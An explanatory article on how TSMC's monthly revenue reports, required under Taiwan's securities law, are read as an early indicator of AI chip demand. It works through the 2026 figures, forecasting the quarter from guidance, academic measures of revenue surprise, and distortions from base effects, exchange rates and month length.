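# TSMC's monthly revenue reports as an indicator of demand for AI chips

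## What TSMC publishes each month, and why AI analysts watch it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. It makes most of the processors used to train and run advanced AI systems. Like other companies listed in Taiwan, it must publish each month's sales by about the tenth of the following month. The figures in this monthly revenue report are unaudited and given in New Taiwan dollars (NT$). Investors have long used the report as an early sign of how TSMC's quarter is going. With the AI boom, it has also become a gauge of how fast the world is buying AI chips.

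### TSMC's place in AI chip production

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, design and sell. When it opened in 1987, it was the first company to do only this. The arrangement suits chip designers because almost none of them could justify the cost of an advanced factory alone. TSMC plans to spend US$60 billion to US$64 billion in 2026, much of it on new capacity. It holds about 70% of the world foundry market.

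An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. AMD sells a line called Instinct, and Google develops its own design, the TPU, with Broadcom. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are TSMC customers. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, Nvidia's Blackwell processors and AMD's Instinct MI300 series belong to what TSMC calls its 5-nanometre generation. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation with finer circuits.

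Accelerator designers choose TSMC largely because of those finer circuits. Data-centre chips have to calculate fast without using too much electricity, and each new generation helps with both. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives for comparable technology, but each has a much smaller share of the accelerator business. Switching manufacturers is also slow, since engineers must rework a design for each manufacturer's process.

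An accelerator needs very fast memory beside its processor, and the step that joins the two is called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of this work itself, in a process called CoWoS, so on many accelerators it earns revenue from both making the processor and packaging it. *Chip manufacturing*, from heise online, calculated from the results for late 2025 that TSMC earned around 85% of its revenue from making chips and most of the rest from advanced packaging.

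Analysts use TSMC's revenue to measure AI demand because TSMC supplies nearly all the competing AI chip companies. If Google's TPUs took business from Nvidia, Nvidia's sales would fall while TSMC's might barely change. But TSMC also makes phone and laptop processors, and the monthly total includes them.

### The disclosure rule

TSMC must report its monthly revenue under Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act. According to *The information value of interim accounting disclosures* (Chen and Yu, 2022), since 1988 listed companies have had to disclose the previous month's unaudited net operating revenue within the first ten days of each month. The original Act of 1968 (*證券交易法*), published in the presidential gazette (總統府公報), required listed companies to file one annual and one half-yearly report. Quarterly reports became compulsory only after 1988.

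Some companies published their monthly sales voluntarily, in two business newspapers, before they were required to report them, according to Shen (2015), *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy*, a thesis at National Taiwan University. One of the older studies that Shen reviews used monthly sales from 31 listed companies for 1978 to 1985. Companies now upload the numbers to an official website in a fixed electronic format.

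Under Article 1 of the 1968 Act, the purpose of the whole law is to develop the national economy and protect investment. Shen explains the monthly requirement more narrowly, as a way for investors to learn how a company is doing soon enough to use the information in their decisions. It probably mattered that so many investors were private individuals, with no research department or access to management. Chen and Yu put individuals' share of trading on the Taiwan exchange at more than 90% in the 1990s and still about 60% in 2015.

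The wording of the article is looser than its usual description. In the version that Taiwan's presidential office published in January 2012, *證券交易法* (總統府, 2012), companies must announce the previous month's "operating conditions" by the tenth. The same article sets two slower deadlines:

- Annual accounts are due within three months of the end of the year, after a full audit.
- Accounts for each of the first three quarters are due within 45 days, after a lighter review by accountants.

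The monthly figures are "unaudited" because the monthly clause does not mention an accountant. Article 174 of the same text still sets a prison term of one to seven years for false entries in business documents that the law requires, which would seem to include the monthly statement.

Taiwan is unusual in legally requiring listed companies in general, including chip manufacturers, to publish monthly sales figures. Taiwanese researchers often present the rule as peculiar to their own market, and *台灣股市的未預期月營收*, by 陳, 劉 and 蕭, calls it unique. Some companies elsewhere have also published monthly sales figures. Chen and Yu cite research on American retailers that did so between 1993 and 2001.

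Taiwan adopted international accounting standards in 2013, and since January of that year TSMC has reported only consolidated revenue, the combined sales of the parent company and its subsidiaries. The monthly figure therefore includes its foreign subsidiaries' sales to outside customers as well as the output of its factories in Taiwan. This change affects comparisons of figures over many years.

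### The October 2026 report, line by line

TSMC's monthly reports are very short. The August 2026 report, which is typical, has two sentences of figures, followed by the names of two spokespeople and an e-mail address for journalists. Every report gives the same four figures.

The first is the month's net revenue, which was NT$586.89 billion for October 2026, or about US$18.5 billion at the exchange rate TSMC assumes for the quarter. Net revenue means sales after returns and discounts, not profit. October's revenue was a record for TSMC. The previous high was NT$514.81 billion in August, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026).

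Next comes month-on-month growth, the percentage change from the month before. September's sales were NT$511.86 billion, so October's were 14.7% higher.

Headlines usually report year-on-year growth, the percentage change from the same month a year earlier. TSMC reported sales of NT$367.47 billion for October 2025, and its October 2026 sales were 59.7% higher. Comparing the same month in each year removes much of the seasonal pattern in chip sales, but the result also depends on how strong or weak the earlier month was.

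The last figure is the total for the year so far. From January to October 2026, TSMC sold NT$4,485.6 billion worth of chips and services, 43.3% more than in the same months of 2025. That already exceeds its sales for all of 2025, which were about NT$3,810 billion.

TSMC also keeps a running table for investors, *2026 Monthly Revenue* (TSMC, 2026), with each month's sales to the nearest million. The figures below through August come from that table. The September and October figures come from *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

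| Month of 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change on previous month | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.26 | – | +36.8% |
| February | 317.66 | −20.8% | +22.2% |
| March | 415.19 | +30.7% | +45.2% |
| April | 410.73 | −1.1% | +17.5% |
| May | 416.98 | +1.5% | +30.1% |
| June | 442.68 | +6.2% | +67.9% |
| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
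| September | 511.86 | −0.6% | about +55% |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% |

The overall trend in sales is clearly upward, but the growth rate in the last column is unsteady. It fell from 45.2% in March to 17.5% in April, although sales hardly changed.

The monthly report omits most of what an AI analyst would like to know. It has no profit figure, and it does not name customers or divide sales by product category or manufacturing generation, so accelerators, phone processors and car chips are counted together. It also leaves out new orders, the number of chips shipped and their prices, so a rise in revenue could come from more chips, more expensive chips or both. Revenue records work that TSMC has delivered, and an advanced chip takes months to make, so October's sales reflect decisions customers made well before October.

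TSMC doesn't explain the change in its standard text either. The explanations in the news, including headlines that credit AI for a record month, come from journalists and analysts, and they vary. October's sales were NT$75 billion higher than September's. 黃 attributes the rise to Apple's seasonal stocking up for new iPhones and to demand for AI chips and advanced manufacturing. EconoTimes cites unnamed analysts who linked it to AI applications and demand for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. For September, the analysts in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) named both AI and smartphone orders. These explanations are plausible, but none can be checked against the four figures.

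### The calendar of a quarter

TSMC publishes its sales for each quarter in three monthly reports, followed by the full results. For the third quarter of 2026, it published July's sales on 10 August, August's on 10 September and September's on 8 October. It presented the full results for the quarter on 15 October, a month before the legal deadline.

If the tenth is a holiday, Shen notes, a company may wait until the next trading day to publish its monthly report. TSMC has tended to publish early instead. Its April 2026 report appeared on Friday 8 May because the tenth was a Sunday.

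TSMC's monthly revenue figures for July to September add up to NT$1,494.24 billion, the same total it reported in its quarterly results on 15 October. The quarter's sales in New Taiwan dollars had therefore been public for a week. Analysts use the earlier monthly figures to estimate the quarter while it is still running, because July's came out 66 days before the results and August's 35 days before.

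The quarterly results include profit and margins, which the monthly reports leave out. Net profit for the third quarter was NT$763.06 billion, 68.7% more than a year earlier. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that the gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, fell from the previous quarter to 66.4% as shipments of 2-nanometre chips grew. The monthly reports could not have revealed that fall, because the same shipments appeared there only as higher sales.

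The quarterly results also divide revenue by manufacturing generation and by the use of the chip. *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026) gives the third-quarter shares of revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes its chips, as 33% for 3-nanometre technology, 28% for 5-nanometre, 10% for 7-nanometre and 8% for 2-nanometre. The categories of use include smartphones and high-performance computing (HPC). AI accelerators fall under HPC, along with other processors and networking chips, so even the quarterly results don't show AI revenue separately.

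TSMC also issues guidance on the same occasion, giving the range in which it expects the next quarter's revenue to fall. The range is in US dollars and assumes a stated exchange rate. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the guidance is US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion, at NT$31.8 to the dollar. The middle of that range is 58% above revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 14% above revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC also forecasts full-year growth in dollars, and in October it raised that forecast to about 44%, from slightly more than 40% in July.

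Press reports usually judge a company's results against the consensus, which is the average of the outside forecasts that a data firm has collected. That average can include very few forecasts. For the third quarter of 2025, the Associated Press summary *TSMC* (2025) compared TSMC's revenue of US$33.1 billion with the US$31.5 billion that three analysts had expected. TSMC had by then published its sales for all three months in New Taiwan dollars, so the 5% gap suggests that some of the estimates were out of date. This is a reason to check whose estimates are in a consensus, and when they were last revised, before calling a result a surprise.

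US chip designers typically report revenue much later than TSMC does. Nvidia, for example, publishes its revenue once a quarter. Its third fiscal quarter runs from late July to late October, and the results usually come out in the second half of November. A sale made in the first days of that quarter is therefore not reported for about 16 weeks, and then only as part of a three-month total. TSMC includes a sale made on 1 October in the monthly figure it publishes by 10 November, 40 days later.

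TSMC also comes earlier in the supply chain than Nvidia. After TSMC makes a processor, the chip still has to be packaged, tested and built into a server, so a chip counted in TSMC's October sales may not appear in Nvidia's sales until a later quarter.

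## How the monthly figures are used to forecast the quarter

To estimate a quarter's revenue partway through, analysts usually start with TSMC's guidance. They convert it into New Taiwan dollars and subtract the monthly revenue already published, which leaves the amount TSMC would need in the remaining months to meet the guidance.

### The fourth quarter of 2026 after one month

At the assumed rate of NT$31.8 to the dollar, the guidance of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion comes to NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion, with a midpoint of NT$1,695 billion. October's revenue of NT$586.89 billion is 34.6% of the midpoint, slightly more than a third. The table shows how much revenue that leaves for November and December.

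| Point in the guidance range | Quarter's revenue (NT$ billion) | Left after October (NT$ billion) | Average needed in November and December (NT$ billion) | Compared with October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1,663 | 1,076 | 538 | −8.3% |
| Midpoint | 1,695 | 1,108 | 554 | −5.6% |
| Top | 1,727 | 1,140 | 570 | −2.9% |

黃 worked out the figure for the top of the range on the day the October report appeared. TSMC doesn't need any further growth to get there. If November and December only matched October, the quarter would come to NT$1,761 billion, about 2% above the top. (All these amounts hold only if the dollar averages NT$31.8 over the quarter; a stronger dollar would raise them.)

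The later months may well be lower, though, because October is often the best month of the fourth quarter. Its share of the quarter's revenue was 33.6% in 2022, 38.9% in 2023, 36.2% in 2024 and 35.1% in 2025, calculated from TSMC's *2022 Monthly Revenue*, *2023 Monthly Revenue*, *2024 Monthly Revenue* and *2025 Monthly Revenue*. If October's share in 2026 matched 2025's, the quarter would reach NT$1,671 billion, in the lower half of the guidance range. The 2023 share would give NT$1,510 billion, and the 2022 share NT$1,746 billion. These estimates span NT$236 billion, while the guidance range spans only NT$64 billion, so October's figure alone is a much poorer guide to the quarter than TSMC's forecast.

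TSMC's quarterly revenue guidance has lately been too low. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the guidance in TSMC (2025) was equivalent to NT$985 billion to NT$1,022 billion at the company's assumed exchange rate, and revenue was NT$1,046 billion. For the first quarter of 2026, the top of the range in TSMC (2026) was NT$1,131 billion, and revenue was NT$1,134 billion. Revenue also exceeded the range in the third quarter of 2026, so TSMC has beaten its guidance, converted to NT dollars in this way, in at least three of the last four completed quarters.

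The same calculation would have given too low a forecast a year ago. In November 2025, Taiwan News reported that the guidance left NT$309 billion to NT$327 billion for each of the last two months of the year. TSMC's revenue was then NT$344 billion in November and NT$335 billion in December. On this record, it seems sensible to forecast towards the top of the range for the current quarter. However, the evidence is limited to three quarters during an AI boom, and the same approach would give too high a forecast once demand fell short.

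### The third quarter of 2026, from guidance to results

The third quarter shows how each monthly report narrows the estimate of quarterly revenue. In July, TSMC (2026) forecast revenue of US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion at NT$32 to the dollar, or NT$1,427 billion to NT$1,466 billion. After July's sales were reported on 10 August, August and September had to average NT$489 billion for the quarter to reach the midpoint of that range. August's sales, reported on 10 September, were NT$515 billion. September then needed only NT$464 billion for the quarter to reach the midpoint and NT$483 billion to reach the top, and its sales were NT$512 billion.

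Analysts' forecasts for the third quarter of 2026 were lower than TSMC's July and August sales suggested. According to KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026), a Reuters report, the data firm LSEG put expected revenue at NT$1.46 trillion, using forecasts from 19 analysts. With July and August already public, that total left about NT$478 billion for September, 7% less than in August. In the previous four years, September's sales had ranged from 4.5% below August's to 0.4% above. Applying those changes to August 2026 gives quarterly revenue of NT$1.474 trillion to NT$1.499 trillion, which is above the consensus forecast even at the low end.

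The September report, published on 8 October, brought third-quarter revenue to NT$1,494.2 billion. In *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, published the same day, 권 (2026) calculated that this was about 2.3% above the consensus forecast.

When the full results followed on 15 October, the main news was profit. LSEG's estimate of net profit on 8 October was NT$740.8 billion. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) gives LSEG's estimate on the day of the results as NT$746.3 billion, from 16 analysts. The two estimates may not cover the same analysts, but they suggest that analysts raised their profit forecasts by less than 1% after learning that revenue was 2.3% higher than they had expected. The published revenue supported a larger increase. LSEG's estimates of 8 October implied a net profit margin of 50.7%, which would give a profit of NT$758 billion on the published revenue.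 Actual profit was NT$763 billion.

The results also gave revenue in US dollars, the currency of TSMC's guidance. Revenue was US$46.72 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). That is 2% above the top of TSMC's range. Operating profit was 58.7% of revenue, above TSMC's forecast of 56% to 58%. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said its earlier forecast for AI accelerator revenue through 2029 may be conservative (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins*).

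### A formula for the revenue surprise

Guidance and consensus both rest on somebody's judgement. Researchers who study hundreds of companies at once need a measure of surprise that they can calculate the same way for each. Chen and Yu use this one in *The information value of interim accounting disclosures*:

revenue surprise = (actual revenue − expected revenue) ÷ standard deviation of past surprises

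expected revenue = revenue in the same month a year earlier + average year-on-year change over the previous 24 months

Starting from the same month a year earlier accounts for seasonal patterns, and adding the average change accounts for growth. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely past surprises have varied, makes steady and erratic companies comparable. Chen and Yu use revenue per share, but TSMC's share count hardly changes, so total revenue gives nearly the same result.

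For October 2026, the starting point is the NT$367.47 billion of October 2025. The average change looks laborious, since it requires 24 subtractions, but most of the terms cancel. Sales from October 2024 to September 2025 enter the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. That leaves the total for October 2025 to September 2026, minus the total for October 2023 to September 2024. In billions of New Taiwan dollars:

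(4,944.82 − 2,651.38) ÷ 24 = 95.56

367.47 + 95.56 = 463.03

Actual sales were NT$586.89 billion, NT$123.86 billion (27%) above the expected figure. The same calculation gives the following results for earlier months of 2026, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Month of 2026 | Expected (NT$ billion) | Actual (NT$ billion) | Difference (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 427.0 | 410.7 | −16.3 |
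| May | 396.8 | 417.0 | +20.2 |
| June | 341.8 | 442.7 | +100.9 |
| July | 406.6 | 467.6 | +61.0 |
| August | 421.9 | 514.8 | +92.9 |
| September | 422.0 | 511.9 | +89.9 |
| October | 463.0 | 586.9 | +123.9 |

The last step is easier to calculate by hand in a slightly different version. *Is maximum daily return a lottery?* (Wang and Lien, 2022) divides by the standard deviation of the 24 year-on-year changes themselves. For TSMC, that standard deviation is about NT$40 billion, which gives October 2026 a score of about 3.1. In the paper's sample of Taiwanese companies, a score above roughly 0.33 was in the top 30%.

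October's sales were only 4% above the average of NT$565 billion a month implied by the midpoint of TSMC's 15 October guidance, so they would not have astonished anyone who follows the company. The formula uses only past sales and is slow to reflect faster growth. From June to September 2026, TSMC's monthly sales averaged NT$171 billion more than a year earlier, but the formula added only NT$96 billion for October. This lag accounts for much of the "surprise" in October's figure.

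### What studies of Taiwanese companies found

Chen and Yu applied their measure to 50,413 monthly observations from 1,049 Taiwanese companies between 2003 and 2015. They left out financial and construction companies, which account for revenue differently, and companies covered by fewer than two analysts.

A company's surprises tended to persist from one month to the next, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A company that sold more than expected in May was therefore likely to do so again in June. A good first month adds to the quarter's total and also raises the odds of a good second and third.

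Analysts raised their profit forecasts after good revenue surprises in the monthly reports and cut them after bad ones, but too little and too slowly. They were still adjusting two months later, and even then the companies with the best surprises tended to earn more than forecast. TSMC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 fits this pattern, although one quarter isn't enough to confirm it.

To see how investors responded, Chen and Yu sorted companies each month into five equal groups by the size of their surprise. They compared the groups' share returns after subtracting the return on shares of similar size and valuation. The top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 1.94 percentage points over six trading days around the announcement, and by another 1.33 points over the next 18. The gaps were smaller for large companies, at 1.56 and 1.21 points.

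An investor who waits for the report on the tenth of the month would miss some of the first gain, because the six days begin three trading days before publication. 陳, 劉 and 蕭 found that institutional investors bought shares before good monthly surprises and sold before bad ones. These institutions may have had better forecasts or early word of the figures. The later 1.33% is the better measure of what an investor who waits for the report could have gained, before trading costs.

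Chen and Yu found no further rise in the shares of companies with good revenue surprises once those companies had announced their quarterly earnings. They contrast this with earlier research on American companies, which publish revenue and earnings together and whose share prices kept moving in the direction of the revenue surprise after the announcement. Monthly reporting seems to let investors absorb the news sooner.

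Other studies of Taiwan's monthly reporting rule broadly agree that the reports contain useful news. Shen criticized earlier studies because they often used small samples or lacked the actual publication dates, and because many of their results were not statistically significant. Using the actual dates of 18,782 reports from 2013 and 2014, Shen found that share prices moved with the news and reacted more strongly when it was bad. They also reacted more strongly to good news when it looked likely to last.

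Wang and Lien studied shares that hit Taiwan's daily limit on price rises. Shares that hit the limit often in one month tended to do poorly afterwards, apparently because individual investors had bought them as a gamble. This reversal disappeared when monthly revenue news was behind the rise. They also found that the monthly reports made quarterly earnings announcements much less important.

### Applying the averages to TSMC

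These findings are about Taiwanese companies in general, and TSMC is far from typical. The average market value in Chen and Yu's sample was NT$34 billion. 黃 put TSMC's at about NT$59 trillion on 10 November 2026, more than 1,700 times as much. Even the study's "large" companies are only those above the median size on the Taiwan exchange. Companies in the sample had about six analysts each on average, while LSEG's revenue estimate for TSMC draws on 19. With so many people following TSMC, someone who is slow to read the monthly report can probably profit less from it.

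The sample also ends in 2015, well before the AI boom. A rule that compares sales growth with its average over the past two years works tolerably when growth is steady, but TSMC's growth has sped up so much that the rule now produces a large positive surprise month after month. Most investors will have priced in much of that already. For TSMC now, the gap between reported sales and the guidance or an up-to-date consensus forecast is probably a better measure of news.

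A gap of 1% or 2% between groups of companies is also a poor guide to how one share will move in one month, because each group contains dozens of companies whose individual ups and downs largely cancel out. TSMC's shares rose 2.24% on 10 November, the day of the October report. On 8 October they fell 1.35% before the September figures were out, KSL reported. Ordinary daily movements can easily hide an effect of the size that Chen and Yu measured.

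All of this research concerns the shares and profits of the company that publishes the report. Investors in AI often want to use TSMC's sales to predict something else, such as Nvidia's next results or share price. That requires separate evidence, because Nvidia's shares may already reflect its order book by the time TSMC reports.

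## Why one month's growth rate can mislead

Since January 2025, the year-on-year growth rate in TSMC's monthly reports has ranged from 16.9% to 67.9%, and much of that variation has little to do with demand for chips. The figures below come from TSMC's monthly tables, except those for September and October 2026, which KSL and 黃 reported.

| Month | 2025 revenue (NT$ billion) | Growth on 2024 | 2026 revenue (NT$ billion) | Growth on 2025 |
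|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 293.3 | 35.9% | 401.3 | 36.8% |
| February | 260.0 | 43.1% | 317.7 | 22.2% |
| March | 286.0 | 46.5% | 415.2 | 45.2% |
| April | 349.6 | 48.1% | 410.7 | 17.5% |
| May | 320.5 | 39.6% | 417.0 | 30.1% |
| June | 263.7 | 26.9% | 442.7 | 67.9% |
| July | 323.2 | 25.8% | 467.6 | 44.7% |
| August | 335.8 | 33.8% | 514.8 | 53.3% |
| September | 331.0 | 31.4% | 511.9 | 54.6% |
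| October | 367.5 | 16.9% | 586.9 | 59.7% |
| November | 343.6 | 24.5% | – | – |
| December | 335.0 | 20.4% | – | – |

Growth was just as uneven in 2024, with peaks of 59.6% in April and 57.8% in December. Sales for the full year rose 33.9%.

### The June 2026 surge

TSMC's monthly sales rose by 7.8% between April and June 2026, from NT$410.7 billion to NT$442.7 billion, but year-on-year growth rose from 17.5% to 67.9%. Most of that jump is a base effect, a change in the growth rate caused by an unusual figure a year earlier. April 2025 was a very strong month and June 2025 was a weak one. If sales in June 2026 had only equalled those in April 2026, year-on-year growth in June would still have been about 56%.

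TSMC's revenue in June 2026 was 67.9% higher than in June 2025, but June had the highest revenue of any month in its quarter in 2026 and the lowest in 2025. For April to June together, TSMC reported growth of 36.0%.

The exchange rate caused part of the drop in TSMC's June 2025 revenue. TSMC bills mostly in US dollars, so its sales in New Taiwan dollars (NT$) shrink when that currency strengthens. The NT dollar jumped on 2 and 5 May 2025, to little more than NT$29 per US dollar, Focus Taiwan reported. The US dollar averaged NT$32.64 in April and NT$29.69 in June, according to Taiwan's central bank. At the monthly average rates, TSMC's sales were about US$10.7 billion in April, US$10.6 billion in May and US$8.9 billion in June. Sales fell 17% from April to June in US dollars and 25% in NT dollars, so the exchange rate accounts for about a third of the NT-dollar drop.

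It is less clear why dollar sales fell, and the monthly totals aren't enough to determine the cause. Customers may have moved deliveries up to April and May because they feared US tariffs. But advanced chips take months to make, so customers who became worried in April could only have asked for earlier delivery of chips already in production. The dip may also have been ordinary variation in the timing of sales. June was also the weakest month of its quarter in 2024, at 12% below April.

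### The exchange rate

The growth rates in the two currencies are related like this:

1 + NT$ growth = (1 + US$ growth) × (1 + change in NT$ per US dollar)

If a US dollar is worth 5% more NT dollars than a year earlier, TSMC's sales in NT dollars grow by 5% even when its sales in US dollars are flat.

In October 2026, TSMC's sales grew 59.7% from a year earlier in NT$, but a quick estimate from press reports puts growth in US dollars at 50% to 51%. EconoTimes converted the month's sales to US$17.81 billion, and its article *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) cites a CNBC figure of US$17.88 billion. For October 2025, Taiwan News gave US$11.86 billion, and *TSMC breaks one record after another* (Han, 2025) gave US$11.87 billion.

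The 2026 conversions imply a rate of NT$32.8 to NT$33.0 to the dollar, apparently the rate in November, when the reports appeared. But TSMC made the sales in October, when the dollar was worth less. It stood at NT$31.895 on 12 October and NT$32.338 on 16 October, according to 黃 (2026), in *外資近一週提款近180億美元、新台幣週貶6.5角 央行罕見盤中喊話穩匯市*. The November figures in 黃 (2026), in *台灣經濟強勁 台幣11月卻重貶4.68角！央行揭貶值主因、重申無特定防守價位*, suggest that it ended October at about NT$32.48. A reasonable estimate of October's average is NT$32.2, compared with the central bank's average of NT$30.633 for October 2025.

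change in NT$ per US dollar = 32.2 ÷ 30.633 − 1 = 5.1%

US$ growth = 1.597 ÷ 1.051 − 1 = 52%

Any average exchange rate between NT$32.0 and NT$32.5 to the US dollar would give growth of 51% to 53%. The exchange rate therefore added seven to nine percentage points to October's headline growth rate.

The central bank attributed the weak NT dollar to a global fall in technology shares, which it linked to worries about the valuation and financing of AI companies. Foreign investors sold Taiwanese shares and took the money out of the country, which pushed the currency down. Doubts about AI therefore helped to raise the headline growth rate, which many people treat as evidence of AI demand.

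Over a longer period, revenue growth differs considerably between the two currencies. TSMC publishes growth in both with its quarterly results. In the table, the dollar figure for the first quarter of 2025 comes from insideHPC's *TSMC Reports Q1 YoY Revenue Growth of 42%* (2025), and the second-quarter dollar figure is an estimate from monthly sales and the central bank's average exchange rates.

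| Quarter | Growth in NT$ | Growth in US$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 41.6% | 35.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 38.6% | about 44% |
| Q3 2025 | 30.3% | 40.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 20.5% | 25.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.1% | 40.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 50.9% | 41.2% |

TSMC's year-over-year revenue growth in US dollars was 41% in the third quarter of 2025 and again a year later. In NT dollars, growth seemed to speed up from 30% to 51%, because the NT dollar was unusually strong in the summer of 2025. That lowered NT-dollar growth that year and raised it the next.

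The exchange rate also matters when analysts compare sales with TSMC's guidance, which is in US dollars. On 8 October 2026 they knew that third-quarter sales were NT$1,494.24 billion, but not what TSMC would report in dollars. Sales exceeded the top of the guidance range, US$45.8 billion, only if the dollar had averaged less than NT$32.63. A week later Nordqvist reported sales of US$46.72 billion, which implies an average of NT$31.98, almost exactly the NT$32 that TSMC had assumed. The quarter therefore beat guidance in either currency. By late October, however, the dollar had briefly passed NT$32.7, according to 黃 (2026), in *外資下半年加速匯出！近4個月提款逾1.7兆 央行揭新台幣貶值壓力*. Anyone who converted the quarter's sales at that rate would have wrongly placed them inside the guidance range.

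### Short months and late shipments

TSMC doesn't adjust its monthly revenue figures for the length of the month. In 2026, revenue fell 20.8% from NT$401 billion in January to NT$318 billion in February, then rose 30.7% to NT$415 billion in March. Revenue per calendar day fell 12.4%, from NT$12.9 billion to NT$11.3 billion, then rose 18.1% to NT$13.4 billion. The shorter month accounts for about 40% of February's drop.

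Adjusting for the number of days in each month also changes some of the recent figures. September 2026 sales were 0.6% below August's, but September has one day fewer, and sales per day rose 2.7%. October's sales rose 14.7% from September's, or 11.0% per day.

Differences in month length don't affect year-on-year growth, except in February when one of the two years is a leap year. February 2025 had 28 days and February 2024 had 29, so revenue grew 43.1% in total but 48.3% per day.

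Holidays that change dates each year are harder to correct for. The Lunar New Year fell in late January in 2025 and in mid-February in 2026. TSMC's factories run through the holiday, but some of the companies that ship or receive its chips may slow down. The change in timing could be one reason revenue growth dropped from 36.8% in January 2026 to 22.2% in February. Revenue for the two months combined grew 29.9%.

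The timing of deliveries can affect a month's growth rate as much as the calendar does. TSMC generally records a sale when it hands over the goods, so a batch that leaves on 1 April instead of 31 March counts towards a different month. Suppose that three days' worth of March 2026 sales, about NT$40 billion, had been recorded in April instead. With no change in demand, March's growth would have been 31% instead of 45%, and April's 29% instead of 17.5%. An earthquake that stopped production for a few days could also delay sales, some of them perhaps until a later quarter.

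### The October 2025 scare

On 10 November 2025, TSMC reported October sales of NT$367.47 billion, up 11.0% from September and 16.9% from a year earlier. These were its highest monthly sales up to then, but the year-on-year growth was the slowest since February 2024. *TSMC's Monthly Sales Growth Hits Lowest Since Feb 2024* (Outlook Business, 2025) treated the slowdown as a possible sign that AI demand was falling. Han's article on TSMC's run of records used the same figures and attributed the latest record to AI demand.

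Investors were already nervous. Technology shares had dropped sharply the week before over fears that they were too expensive, and the investor Michael Burry's firm had disclosed bets against Nvidia. But Outlook Business also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just asked TSMC for more chips, and that C.C. Wei had told analysts in October that TSMC's capacity was very tight.

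TSMC's year-on-year revenue growth fell from 31.4% in September 2025 to 16.9% in October 2025, even though sales rose between those two months. Much of the slowdown came from the higher base in October 2024. Sales rose 24.8% from the previous month that October, according to TSMC (2024), and passed NT$300 billion for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts strong year-on-year revenue growth* (2024).

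The exchange rate made October's growth look slower in NT dollars. A US dollar was worth 4.5% fewer NT dollars than in October 2024, and in US dollars October's revenue grew about 22.5%. For August to October together, growth in US dollars was about 34%. That was still slower than the third quarter's 40.8%, but the slowdown was much less alarming than October's alone.

Growth stayed slow for the rest of the year, at 24.5% in November and 20.4% in December. Even so, the quarter's sales of NT$1,046 billion beat TSMC's guidance. At US$33.73 billion, they were about 3% above the midpoint.

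Sales fell short of analysts' forecast, which Outlook Business put at growth of 27.4% for the quarter without stating the currency. The forecast was probably in US dollars, because it would then mean sales of about US$34.2 billion, only a little above the guidance range. In NT dollars it would mean NT$1,106 billion, or about NT$369 billion in each of the last two months, far more than the guidance implied. TSMC reported growth of 25.5% in US dollars, which left sales about US$0.5 billion below the forecast. If the forecast was in NT dollars, the miss was much larger, because growth in that currency was only 20.5%.

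Worries about slower growth were justified, at least for one quarter, as dollar sales rose just 1.9% from the third quarter to the fourth. Later sales were much harder to reconcile with the idea that AI demand was drying up. Dollar sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 40.6% higher than a year earlier and 6.4% higher than in the previous quarter (TSMC, 2026). They then rose 12.0% in the second quarter and 16.2% in the third, the last figure from 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

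Wei's remark about capacity suggests another reason for the pause. When a company's factories are full, its sales are limited by how much it can make, so growth can slow even while customers want more. Slower sales growth at TSMC is good evidence of weaker demand only if the company has spare capacity.

### Steadier ways to compare

The simplest remedy is to compare three-month totals with those a year earlier. Sales grew 27.7% for February to April 2026 and 36.0% for April to June, compared with single-month rates of 17.5% for April and 67.9% for June. However, an unusual month still affects three consecutive totals. The weak June of 2025 helped push growth for June to August 2026 up to 54.5%, while growth for July to September, which excludes June, was 50.9%.

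Converting each month's revenue into US dollars at that month's average exchange rate also helps. The rate on the day of the report is easier to find, but it can differ from the average by a few per cent, as it did for October 2026.

Even quarterly growth in dollars can mislead if the quarter used as the base was weak. The midpoint of TSMC's guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies growth of 58% from a year earlier, up from 41.2% in the third quarter, but the base is low because growth was slower in the fourth quarter of 2025. Measured over two years, the guidance and the third quarter's sales both work out to growth of about 41% a year. On this measure, TSMC expects to keep growing at the same fast pace.

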